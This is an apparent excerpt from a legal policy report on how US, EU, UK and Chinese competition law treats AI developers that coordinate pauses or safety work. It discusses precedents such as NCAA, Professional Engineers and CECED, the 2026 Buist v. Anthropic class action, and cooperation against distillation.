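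The auditor could reduce this risk by pausing only the model that failed. Each contract would then make sense on its own, much as a company hires an accountant to check its books whatever its competitors do. But B could carry on while A was paused, which is the problem the third step was meant to solve.

The fourth version is a legal requirement to test and pause. Felstead thinks this would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. They would still need to avoid adding private terms, such as an understanding to stay paused a month longer than the law required.

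### Can safety justify an output restriction?

In the main precedent on output restrictions, the college football case *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that such restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. The Court did not apply that rule to the colleges because their sport depends on some agreement between teams. AI developers would find it hard to claim the same treatment for a pause, since each already builds and sells models without its rivals' consent.

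Among other things, the colleges argued that limiting televised games protected stadium ticket sales. The Court replied that competitors may not shield a product from competition because they fear customers will prefer something else. A developer that wanted a pause because its customers would otherwise leave for a faster rival would be making a similar argument.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a greater obstacle, because the defendant relied on public safety. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. This argument was serious, because an engineer who wins a job with a very low bid may save money on inspections, and if a bridge then collapses, it may kill people who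 had no part in hiring the engineer.

The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition generally produces better results, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition in that industry was too dangerous. The Court added that many goods and services can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous ones would effectively repeal the statute.

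Later decisions have followed the same reasoning. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court rejected a similar defence from dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers. The dentists feared that insurers would misread them and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court unanimously declined to relax the law for agreements that pursue important social aims, and said that requests for such leniency should go to Congress.

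Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because its worst risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But the people under the bridge were not parties to a transaction either. Developers would have to persuade a judge that the size of a possible AI disaster changes the legal principle, and nothing in the 1978 decision suggests that it would.

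*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) may offer developers a better argument. The Supreme Court called for a fuller inquiry into dentists' limits on advertising, because patients cannot easily judge claims about dental work and the limits might have helped the market function. Developers could argue that customers cannot tell whether a model is safe, and that an agreed minimum level of testing lets them buy with confidence. This argument treats safety as part of a product's quality, which antitrust courts are used to considering. It is weaker for disasters that mainly hurt people other than the customers, which are the dangers most likely to make developers want a pause.

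### Restraints that support useful cooperation

Developers have a more promising defence if the pause is part of a larger joint project. US courts distinguish naked restraints from ancillary ones, which are subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary to make it work. William Howard Taft set out the principle as an appeals judge in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898).

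The antitrust lawyer David Lawrence is among those who argue, relying on the ancillary restraints doctrine, that a restraint on competition is lawful when it is a subordinate part of useful cooperation. The usual example is the sale of a business. The buyer of a bakery may insist that the seller not open another one in the same street for two years. The promise reduces competition, but without it the buyer might lose the customers it had just paid for, and the sale might never happen. Courts judge such restraints under the rule of reason and generally uphold them if they are no broader or longer than necessary.

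The fourth step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme might qualify as the joint project. Suppose A and B want to investigate a dangerous capability together. Each may hesitate to share what it learns if the other could use the information to finish its own model first. If both briefly paused development, neither would have that worry, and the investigation could go ahead.

A general agreement to slow AI progress is much harder to defend in this way. If the companies want slower progress for its own sake, the slowdown does not support any other joint project. A court that accepted the slowdown itself as a form of safety cooperation would also have to consider the same argument from a price-fixing cartel that described itself as a joint project to stabilise the market.

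### Applying the cases to the 60-day contract

A and B's original contract contains only a promise not to release for 60 days and a penalty for breaking it. A plaintiff would call this a naked output restriction, and the *NCAA* decision supports that view.

Even if A and B have only postponed their models, as they might argue, the delay disadvantages customers because the industry moves fast. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If A and B held back every new model for 60 days, about half the doubling time, the best model they had on sale would handle tasks about 30% shorter than it otherwise would (1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29). This rough estimate assumes that development continues at the same speed during the delay, and many customers do not need the longest tasks.

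A and B would also want to explain that they signed because each would like to test for longer but can't risk the other releasing first. This is the best ethical argument for the contract, but it may be their worst argument in court, because it amounts to saying that competition makes their industry dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Professional Engineers* (1978). A judge could ask why A does not test for 60 days anyway and advertise its model as the better-tested one. If A answers that customers would buy B's model instead, it is admitting that customers prefer speed and that the contract denies them the choice. A can say that people other than its customers bear much of the danger. That may well be true, but it carries little legal weight under *Professional Engineers*.

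The companies could improve their legal position by rewriting the contract to set up a joint testing project, in which specialists from both sides examine the two unreleased models and share the faults and repairs they find. Neither company would launch until the joint tests were over, because B could otherwise copy A's repairs and launch while A's specialists were still working on B's model. The delay would then protect a project that benefits both companies and their customers.

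If the tests took 20 days, the companies would struggle to justify waiting the other 40. The contract should let each company launch as soon as the joint work no longer depends on its waiting, and it should contain no terms on prices or features. Such a contract would have a fair chance of escaping the per se rule, though A and B could still lose under the rule of reason.

The joint project would also show each company a competitor's unreleased product. An independent laboratory could prevent this, but if it kept each company's results from the other, neither could copy the other's fixes. The companies would then lose their main reason for waiting together, which would weaken their case for a joint delay.

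### Pausing at the same time without an agreement

Companies may watch and respond to their competitors. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had each refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that similar conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, and each distributor had its own business reasons. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a plaintiff to allege, at the start of a lawsuit, facts that make an agreement plausible. Parallel behaviour that fits equally well with independent decisions is not enough. If developer B reads that developer A has paused and concludes that it has good reason to do the same, neither has broken the law.

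Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement a more likely explanation than coincidence or imitation. Typical examples are unexplained matching terms, private contacts shortly before the change, and conduct that would have hurt each company unless its rivals did the same.

That last factor could count against AI developers that pause. In the 60-day example, each developer does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so waiting is against its own interest unless it has some assurance about the other. A plaintiff could use the table to argue that two simultaneous pauses must have involved an understanding. That argument becomes stronger the more persuasively developers describe the pressure to race.

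A public accident can provide an innocent explanation for rivals pausing at about the same time. After the July attack on Hugging Face, every developer with similar agents had its own reasons to stop and check them, including the fear of being the next company in the news. If A then paused one kind of training for two weeks and B paused another for five, a court would have little reason to suspect an agreement. But if their policy chiefs met on a Monday and both companies announced 60-day pauses on Tuesday, with the same conditions for resuming, a jury could reasonably infer that they had agreed to the pauses at the meeting.

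Competitors can form an illegal agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It demanded that they set minimum ticket prices for cinemas that showed films after their first run. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, although there was no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

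The outcome is harder to predict when executives speak publicly. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington allowed a lawsuit to proceed against four large airlines whose executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding flights and seats. Two years later, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Delta and AirTran had colluded on baggage fees, although AirTran's chief executive had told investors that his airline would rather follow than lead on such fees. The first judge had only allegations to consider, while the appeals court had evidence. Public remarks can apparently be enough for a lawsuit to proceed, even if they are not enough to win it.

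### The class action over pacing

Nearly all of these questions arise in *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, a lawsuit that four subscribers filed on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the fullest account of their claims. The subscribers allege a single violation of Section 1, an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to improve their competing models more slowly. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers across the country.

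The plaintiffs object to rivals arranging a slowdown privately. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), and they accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, as Tom's Hardware reports. Nor do they object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is essentially the rule in *Professional Engineers*.

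The plaintiffs say that the companies made their agreement in public, whereas plaintiffs in conspiracy cases usually look for hidden messages. Their complaint contains no evidence from internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer. In it he called for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

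The plaintiffs also allege private coordination before the essay appeared. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. The plaintiffs say company representatives have met regularly in a working group since then. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

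*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, since Amodei openly invited joint action and his competitors replied with approval. But they could agree with his opinion without agreeing to act on it. None of the quoted statements specifies a rate of progress, a release date or a model to hold back. The first step of Amodei's plan, the only one to which Altman specifically committed OpenAI, was to let outside evaluators into the company. A developer can do that alone and without delaying any product.

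The evidence about the working group is potentially more damaging, because it suggests that the companies did more than exchange compliments online, but its importance depends on what they discussed. Hassabis linked the essay to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier, and work on common tests would carry much less legal risk than talks about when to release models. The reported evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI. Its executives are not among the signatories of the July statement, and Lehane did not include it among the companies already working together, so the claim against it seems to rest mostly on Musk's three words.

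Stan reports that the plaintiffs also present an exchange between Amodei and Altman as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for one. But Altman may have thought that the work he had in mind was already lawful. If courts treated a request for legal protection as a sign of guilt, careful companies would stop asking for it.

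The plaintiffs also claim an unusual injury, a loss of quality rather than a rise in price. They argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady stream of improvements, so they get less for the same money if rivals agree to improve more slowly. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". As a hypothetical example, if a subscriber pays $20 a month and the slowdown makes the service worth only $19, the overcharge is $12 a year, or $36 after tripling, and 10 million subscribers could together claim $360 million. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of an antitrust violation have suffered an injury to their property, so the plaintiffs do not need to run a business to sue.

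The plaintiffs would find it difficult to prove that they lost money. They would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, in an industry where nobody can reliably predict the next year's products. They would also have to separate the agreement's effects from those of pauses that a company chose on its own. They concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet shown up in products, because the alleged agreement dates only from September and a model takes months to develop. But they say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. This may help them more with the injunction than with damages, since a private plaintiff can ask a court to prevent a threatened loss.

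The companies did not immediately comment when reporters asked about the lawsuit. Their formal responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a federal judge had refused to let the company separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

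That decision did not settle whether the companies made an agreement. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the working group's records will probably matter more than anything the executives posted on 12 September. Those records should show whether the companies were discussing how to test their models or how long to hold them back.

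## Does the answer change outside the United States?

The plaintiffs in *Buist* rely on American law, but the companies they are suing sell the same models in many other countries. Under European law, a public benefit can justify even an agreement to stop making a product, a defence that US courts have largely ruled out. The companies must prove the benefit, though, and it is much harder to prove that an agreement helps prevent a rare disaster than that it lowers electricity bills.

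### Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's counterpart to Section 1. Paragraph 1 prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement.

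An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that an authority need not examine its effects. Examples include price fixing, limits on output, and payments to a competitor to delay a product. Other agreements break the rule only if they restrict competition "by effect", which an authority must show by studying the market.

The "by object" category resembles the American per se rule, but companies can still defend such an agreement under paragraph 3. They must prove four things:

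1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A and B's 60-day contract would probably restrict competition by object, because it delays two products. To defend it, they would need evidence that the extra testing makes their models safer, a good reason why each could not test alone, and enough competitors outside the contract. Hua and Belfield (2021, *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) call the last requirement a catch-22, because an agreement that leaves more developers outside is easier to defend but does less to slow the race.

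The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that enters an agreement in breach of EU competition law up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to $2 billion for a company with revenue of $20 billion. It can also order the company to end the agreement. The agreement is void, and customers who lost money because of it can sue in national courts. Foreign companies are also liable if their conduct has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU.

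Public statements can count as coordination. In a 2016 case, the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had breached Article 101 by announcing future price increases, although it had found no direct agreement between them. The executives who endorsed pacing online in September 2026 did not announce prices or dates, but more specific promises could raise the same concern. As in the United States, companies are still allowed to adapt to what they see competitors doing.

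### Fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, an AI policy researcher, examined fourteen forms of cooperation under Article 101. The table groups these forms by the risk Hua and Belfield found and the changes they suggest.

| Form of cooperation | Main legal risk | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Assist clause | Competitors agree to stop competing | Decide alone, or cooperate early and keep other competitors in the market |
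| Windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profit | Low, but a joint pledge might discourage growth | Sign separately and take a share only of profits above a threshold |
| Secure enclaves, which isolate software from the rest of a computer | Low between AI and chip companies, higher among AI developers | Follow the rules for open standards |
| Monitoring each other, joint attack testing, incident sharing and reports on computing use | Competitors learn about research, technology or costs | Use an independent third party |
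| Advance notice of research or products | Competitors learn future plans and may agree on a delay | Send the material to a standards body with fixed criteria |
| Lending staff to a competitor | Staff reveal more than the project needs | Separate them from commercial teams, or use a third party's staff |
| Outside auditors | Low if the auditor is independent | Open the audit to all developers and pass on no sensitive data |
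| Rewards for finding bias or safety faults | Generally low | Disclose only what the report needs |
| Shared performance measures and audit trails | Low if the process is open | Keep standards voluntary and access fair |
| Publication and release norms | Low for advice, high for a ban on release | Publish a redacted version or share with a trusted group |

Late use of the assist clause, advance notice to competitors, and norms that forbid a release are the most exposed to competition law. Hua and Belfield think advance notice could restrict competition by object, even if a developer only asks others to point out dangers before it publishes, because competitors learn what is coming and get an opportunity to agree on a delay.

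Their most common remedy is to put an independent body between the developers. This works only if the body keeps each developer's secrets. An EU court upheld a decision against a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a chemicals cartel, even though the consultancy did not sell the chemicals. An auditor that told each developer when the others planned to launch would run a similar risk.

Hua and Belfield argue that fairly simple changes to the cooperation can often reduce the legal risk without defeating its purpose. That seems right for monitoring and testing, which an outside body can do well, but it is less convincing for agreements meant to make competitors slow down.

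### The assist clause as an example

In its charter's assist clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. The clause would typically apply when the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Hua and Belfield assess the promise separately from any later action under it, because an agreement can breach Article 101 even if nobody carries it out.

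The promise falls outside Article 101 if OpenAI makes it alone. If competitors published clauses matching OpenAI's, the Commission might treat the announcements as a way to reach a common understanding. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade other companies to adopt its clause.

Suppose a competitor, X, comes within two years of AGI. OpenAI could slow its work or move its researchers to safety research without dealing with X. Article 101 would not apply, as long as the two companies did not discuss the timing or method. But OpenAI would be keeping only half of its promise, because it would not be helping X.

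If OpenAI helped X build the system, their arrangement would be a research agreement between competitors. A regulation called a block exemption automatically clears research agreements that meet its conditions. Companies with competing products qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. That limit applied when Hua and Belfield wrote, and the Commission kept it when it replaced the regulation in 2023. Two leading developers might well exceed it. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit output, which a promise to stop competing may do.

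OpenAI and X would then have to satisfy the four conditions in paragraph 3. They could argue that cooperation produces a safer system, but they would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe. Competition law normally assumes that a race to innovate gives consumers better products. Hua and Belfield suggest relying instead on savings from combining complementary skills, which are easier to measure. That argument might persuade the Commission, but it has little to do with why OpenAI made the promise.

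The clause's timing is another problem, because it takes effect at about the stage when a product is close to launch. The Commission is more likely to object if two companies join forces that late when each could have finished a product alone. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating earlier, and moving OpenAI's researchers to related work such as safety instead of dismissing them. Earlier cooperation would lower the legal risk, but the companies would have to stop competing before they knew which of them was close to AGI.

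### Washing machines and the value of a public benefit

The best European precedent for a safety agreement is a 1997 agreement among members of CECED, a trade association for appliance manufacturers, to stop making or importing most washing machines in the four lowest categories of the EU's energy label. It covered 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, although the affected machines made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997. The participants eventually accounted for about 95% of the market.

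In decision 2000/475/EC, the European Commission (2000) found that the agreement restricted competition by object because it reduced consumers' choice and stopped manufacturers from competing across the full range of energy efficiency. The Commission still exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. The published decision is dated January 1999, which must be a misprint for 2000, because the decision cites a regulation from June 1999.

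The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price of an efficient machine through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The Commission said the environmental results would give users a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers saved nothing.

The Commission also considered less restrictive measures, including an industry-wide target and an information campaign. It reasoned that information alone would not be enough because buyers do not take into account the harm that pollution does to other people. Manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and technical features. According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters after finding that their benefits outweighed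 the restrictions.

CECED is much more encouraging for developers than *Professional Engineers*, because the Commission accepted a benefit to outsiders as a reason to let competitors restrict choice. It gives more support to a minimum safety standard than to a general pause. Manufacturers could replace the inefficient machines with better ones already available, whereas a pause leaves customers waiting for a new model. The manufacturers could also exceed the minimum, unlike the carmakers that the Commission fined in 2021 for agreeing not to do better than emissions law required.

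The Commission could estimate CECED's benefits from electricity use and the cost of pollution. An estimate of a safety agreement's benefits would be much less certain. Suppose a 60-day delay costs customers €500 million, and an AI disaster would cause €100 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points (€500 million ÷ €100 billion = 0.005). These figures are invented, but even with real ones, a developer would probably struggle to prove that the reduction was 0.5 points rather than 0.05.

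### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2015, the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, rejected an agreement that had a public benefit. Supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had agreed to replace ordinary supermarket chicken by 2020 with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a slower-growing bird with somewhat more space. The ACM surveyed consumers and estimated that they were willing to pay €0.82 more per kilogram for the improvements, which would cost €1.46 per kilogram. Because consumers would lose €0.64 per kilogram, the ACM concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

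An authority that applied this method to AI would ask what customers would pay for a safer model, so it would probably undervalue protection for everyone else.

The ACM reported in 2020 that supermarkets, without relying on the agreement, had since introduced chicken with better welfare standards than it had proposed. This supports the view that competition rewards improvements, at least where a label lets buyers see them.

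### The 2023 guidelines

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors replaced the ones that Hua and Belfield used, and added a chapter on sustainability agreements. Under that chapter, companies may count collective benefits such as cleaner air in an agreement's favour. But the people who benefit must include the affected customers or substantially overlap with them, and the customers' share of the benefit must outweigh the harm they suffer.

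This rule would make the 60-day delay harder to justify. If customers would bear a fifth of the disaster's €100 billion cost, only €20 billion counts. The delay must then reduce the probability of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points, five times as much as before. Developers could still argue for a delay under this rule, because a large enough disaster would harm their customers along with everyone else.

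The chapter also contains a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. The process must be transparent and open to all interested competitors, and participants must not force outsiders to comply. They must be free to adopt stricter standards, exchange no more sensitive information than necessary, and give everyone fair access to the result. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%. Leading AI developers would probably have to rely on the price and quality test. A common method for detecting dangerous capabilities could meet that test, but a pause would be hard to justify because it keeps better products from customers.

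It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines give an open-ended list of aims that includes human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare, but does not mention AI. Developers could argue that preventing a catastrophe protects future generations, whose needs are part of the guidelines' definition of sustainable development. Even if the Commission disagreed, developers could use the ordinary exception in paragraph 3.

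### What the EU competition commissioner said

European leaders responded differently to the pacing debate. On 16 September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, argued that competition in AI reduces risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies (Perlman, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, 2026). Earlier that week, Ribera had said that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*, 2026).

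These positions are compatible if public rules, rather than private agreements, set the pace. Ribera's remarks give developers little reason to expect lenient treatment, though they were not a ruling on any particular agreement. Von der Leyen's call does not amount to permission either. Under EU case law, companies escape Article 101 when a law requires their conduct and leaves them no choice, but not when a government merely encourages it. A binding duty in the EU's AI Act might meet that test.

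### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, is very similar to Article 101. Since Brexit, British courts no longer have to follow new EU judgments, so the two systems may diverge. The UK prohibition can also apply to agreements that companies carry out abroad, if those agreements are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK.

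The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treats agreements on climate change more generously. Its 2023 guidance lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the product. That approach would suit AI safety, but the authority limited it to climate change, so a safety agreement would still have to meet the ordinary test.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. A coordinated pause fits the second prohibition almost exactly. The law allows exceptions for public interests such as energy saving and disaster relief, but the companies must show that their agreement will not severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits.

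The law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. American developers that do not sell their models in China face less risk, but a worldwide pause would have to include Chinese developers, to whom the law plainly applies. If Beijing supported the pause, it could choose not to enforce the law, so the outcome might depend more on politics than on the law's text.

### Why an American exemption would not be enough

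If Congress exempted A and B's 60-day contract from antitrust law, customers in Paris and London would still have to wait for the models, and European and British authorities could still act.

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar conflict in *Wood Pulp* (1988) and upheld the Commission's power to act against foreign producers over their prices in Europe. American exporters relied on the Webb-Pomerene Act, a US law that exempts export cartels. The Court answered that the Act permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could obey both legal systems. A and B would be in the same position, because they could comply with European law by not signing the contract.

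A and B could let each other launch early in Europe, but that would defeat the contract's purpose. A model released in Paris could be just as dangerous as one released in New York, and the pressure to launch first would return. A and B would therefore need approval, or at least reassurance, from antitrust authorities in every major market where the delay applied. In practice, the strictest authority would determine what they could agree to.

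## Has antitrust law actually kept AI developers from cooperating?

The evidence suggests that fear of antitrust law has slowed and narrowed some cooperation between American AI developers, most clearly their cooperation against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Developers still work together despite that fear. A developer may also refuse to work with a rival simply because it doesn't want to, and nobody has shown that developers would slow AI development together if the law allowed it.

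### What the developers say

According to AI Central, Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how" laboratories can work together on safety standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the concern when he asked for a narrow waiver in September 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an essay in favour of new legislation, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also suggested for years that antitrust concerns are a barrier. It adds that employees of some leading developers often say the same at off-the-record events, citing their companies' lawyers.

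These statements are weak evidence, because a company that only wanted an exemption would make them too. Suppose that 90% of the companies deterred by the law would complain about it, and that 60% of the others would too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company was deterred should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing it complain (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6). The percentages are invented, but the companies plainly would gain from an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

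Just Security also has an interest. Its authors developed a legislative proposal on the subject in 2025, and their organisation advised the sponsors of a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026.

### Cautious lawyers

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, predicted that without antitrust guidance or a safe harbour, risk-averse company lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees" (quoted in Just Security).

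Suppose an engineer at developer A finds a prompt that defeats her model's safeguards and probably those of developer B's model. She wants to call her counterpart at B. A's lawyer has to ask what else they might discuss, and whether the call could reveal a launch date. Even if the call goes well, most of the benefit goes to B and the public, while A bears the risk of a lawsuit. The lawyer therefore has little reason to approve the call quickly, and the engineer may not ask next time. This kind of deterrence is hard to document because there is no record of the calls it prevents.

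The Institute's prediction has only partly come true. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws and threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. But both arrangements were formal, so the companies' lawyers could presumably review the terms in advance. Informal contact between engineers may still be as rare as the Institute expected.

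Cybersecurity offers better evidence that lawyers can have this effect. In their 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because lawyers had advised them that it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They thought most of this sharing was lawful and did not intend to challenge it.

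### Distillation as a test case

Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute concerns adversarial distillation of a competitor's model. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Distillation is a useful test of whether antitrust law keeps developers from cooperating, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all lose when a competitor copies their models. If they still fail to act together against it, a lack of commercial interest is a less likely explanation than it would be if they failed to agree on a pause in development.

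In February 2026 each of the three published evidence of distillation, and according to Just Security, their disclosures together revealed industrial-scale campaigns by Chinese laboratories. One developer can miss much of such a campaign. Suppose a laboratory wants 9 million answers, so it opens 3,000 accounts with each of three American developers and asks 1,000 questions from each account. No account looks unusual, since a busy programmer might ask as many. Each developer also sees only a third of the questions. If the developers compared their records, they might find that thousands of accounts across all three services shared a few network addresses.

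The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified four kinds of information that would help:

- account indicators, such as details that several accounts have in common;
- network origins, meaning where the traffic comes from;
- patterns of behaviour, such as questions that arrive at a steady rate all night;
- hashed prompts.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Two developers that receive the same question get the same hash, so they can match the question without showing each other what their customers wrote. Changing one word of the question completely changes an ordinary hash, so a careful copier could avoid a match.

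None of this information concerns prices or release dates, although account details could reveal who a rival's customers are. The legal risk rises when developers move from detecting distillation to stopping it. They might agree on which accounts to close, which could look like a boycott, or agree to offer each new model only to trusted partners for the first few months. Just Security points out that restricting early access works only if every developer with a comparable model takes part, because a copier needs access to just one such model. A court might treat that agreement as an output restriction and hold it illegal per se.

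Meserole testified, according to Just Security, that the Forum's members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. *Just Security*'s later statement that American companies are not collaborating to stop it therefore goes too far. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), says the companies also planned to report publicly on what they found. Meserole's testimony is consistent with both reports, because the companies were working on detection and had not begun to discuss a joint response.

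The government's answer was ambiguous. Ten days after the Bloomberg report, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the companies' effort. He said his division monitored information-sharing in AI and that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A cautious lawyer would probably have paid more attention to the monitoring. In the same month the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but the agencies had issued no guidance on such coordination when the bill appeared in July.

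Meserole testified that US models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller change when it compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That gap went from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither estimate shows how much of the change came from distillation or how much a joint response would have prevented. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

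Meserole's testimony is still the best direct evidence of deterrence, because he told Congress about a specific discussion that did not take place and explained why. But the developers fund the organisation he leads, so he is not a neutral witness. The members may also have commercial reasons for their silence. Closing accounts costs revenue, and Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Forum, may have different interests from the three companies that complained of copying.

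In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. An antitrust safe harbour would not remove the fear of breaking export rules.

### Cooperation without a waiver

Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that his company was working with Anthropic and Google, and said he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express.

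Anthropic took part in these talks although its chief executive thought that some safety conversations required a waiver. Legal doubt evidently did not keep either company away, but it may have limited what they discussed. Lehane also had a good reason to sound confident, since admitting that the talks needed a waiver would have suggested that OpenAI was already breaking the law. And he was speaking about safety conversations, which carry much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down.

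Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in September 2026, also suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety, and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Mondaq reports that he promised anyone from a frontier laboratory who wanted to raise a concern "would get a meeting".

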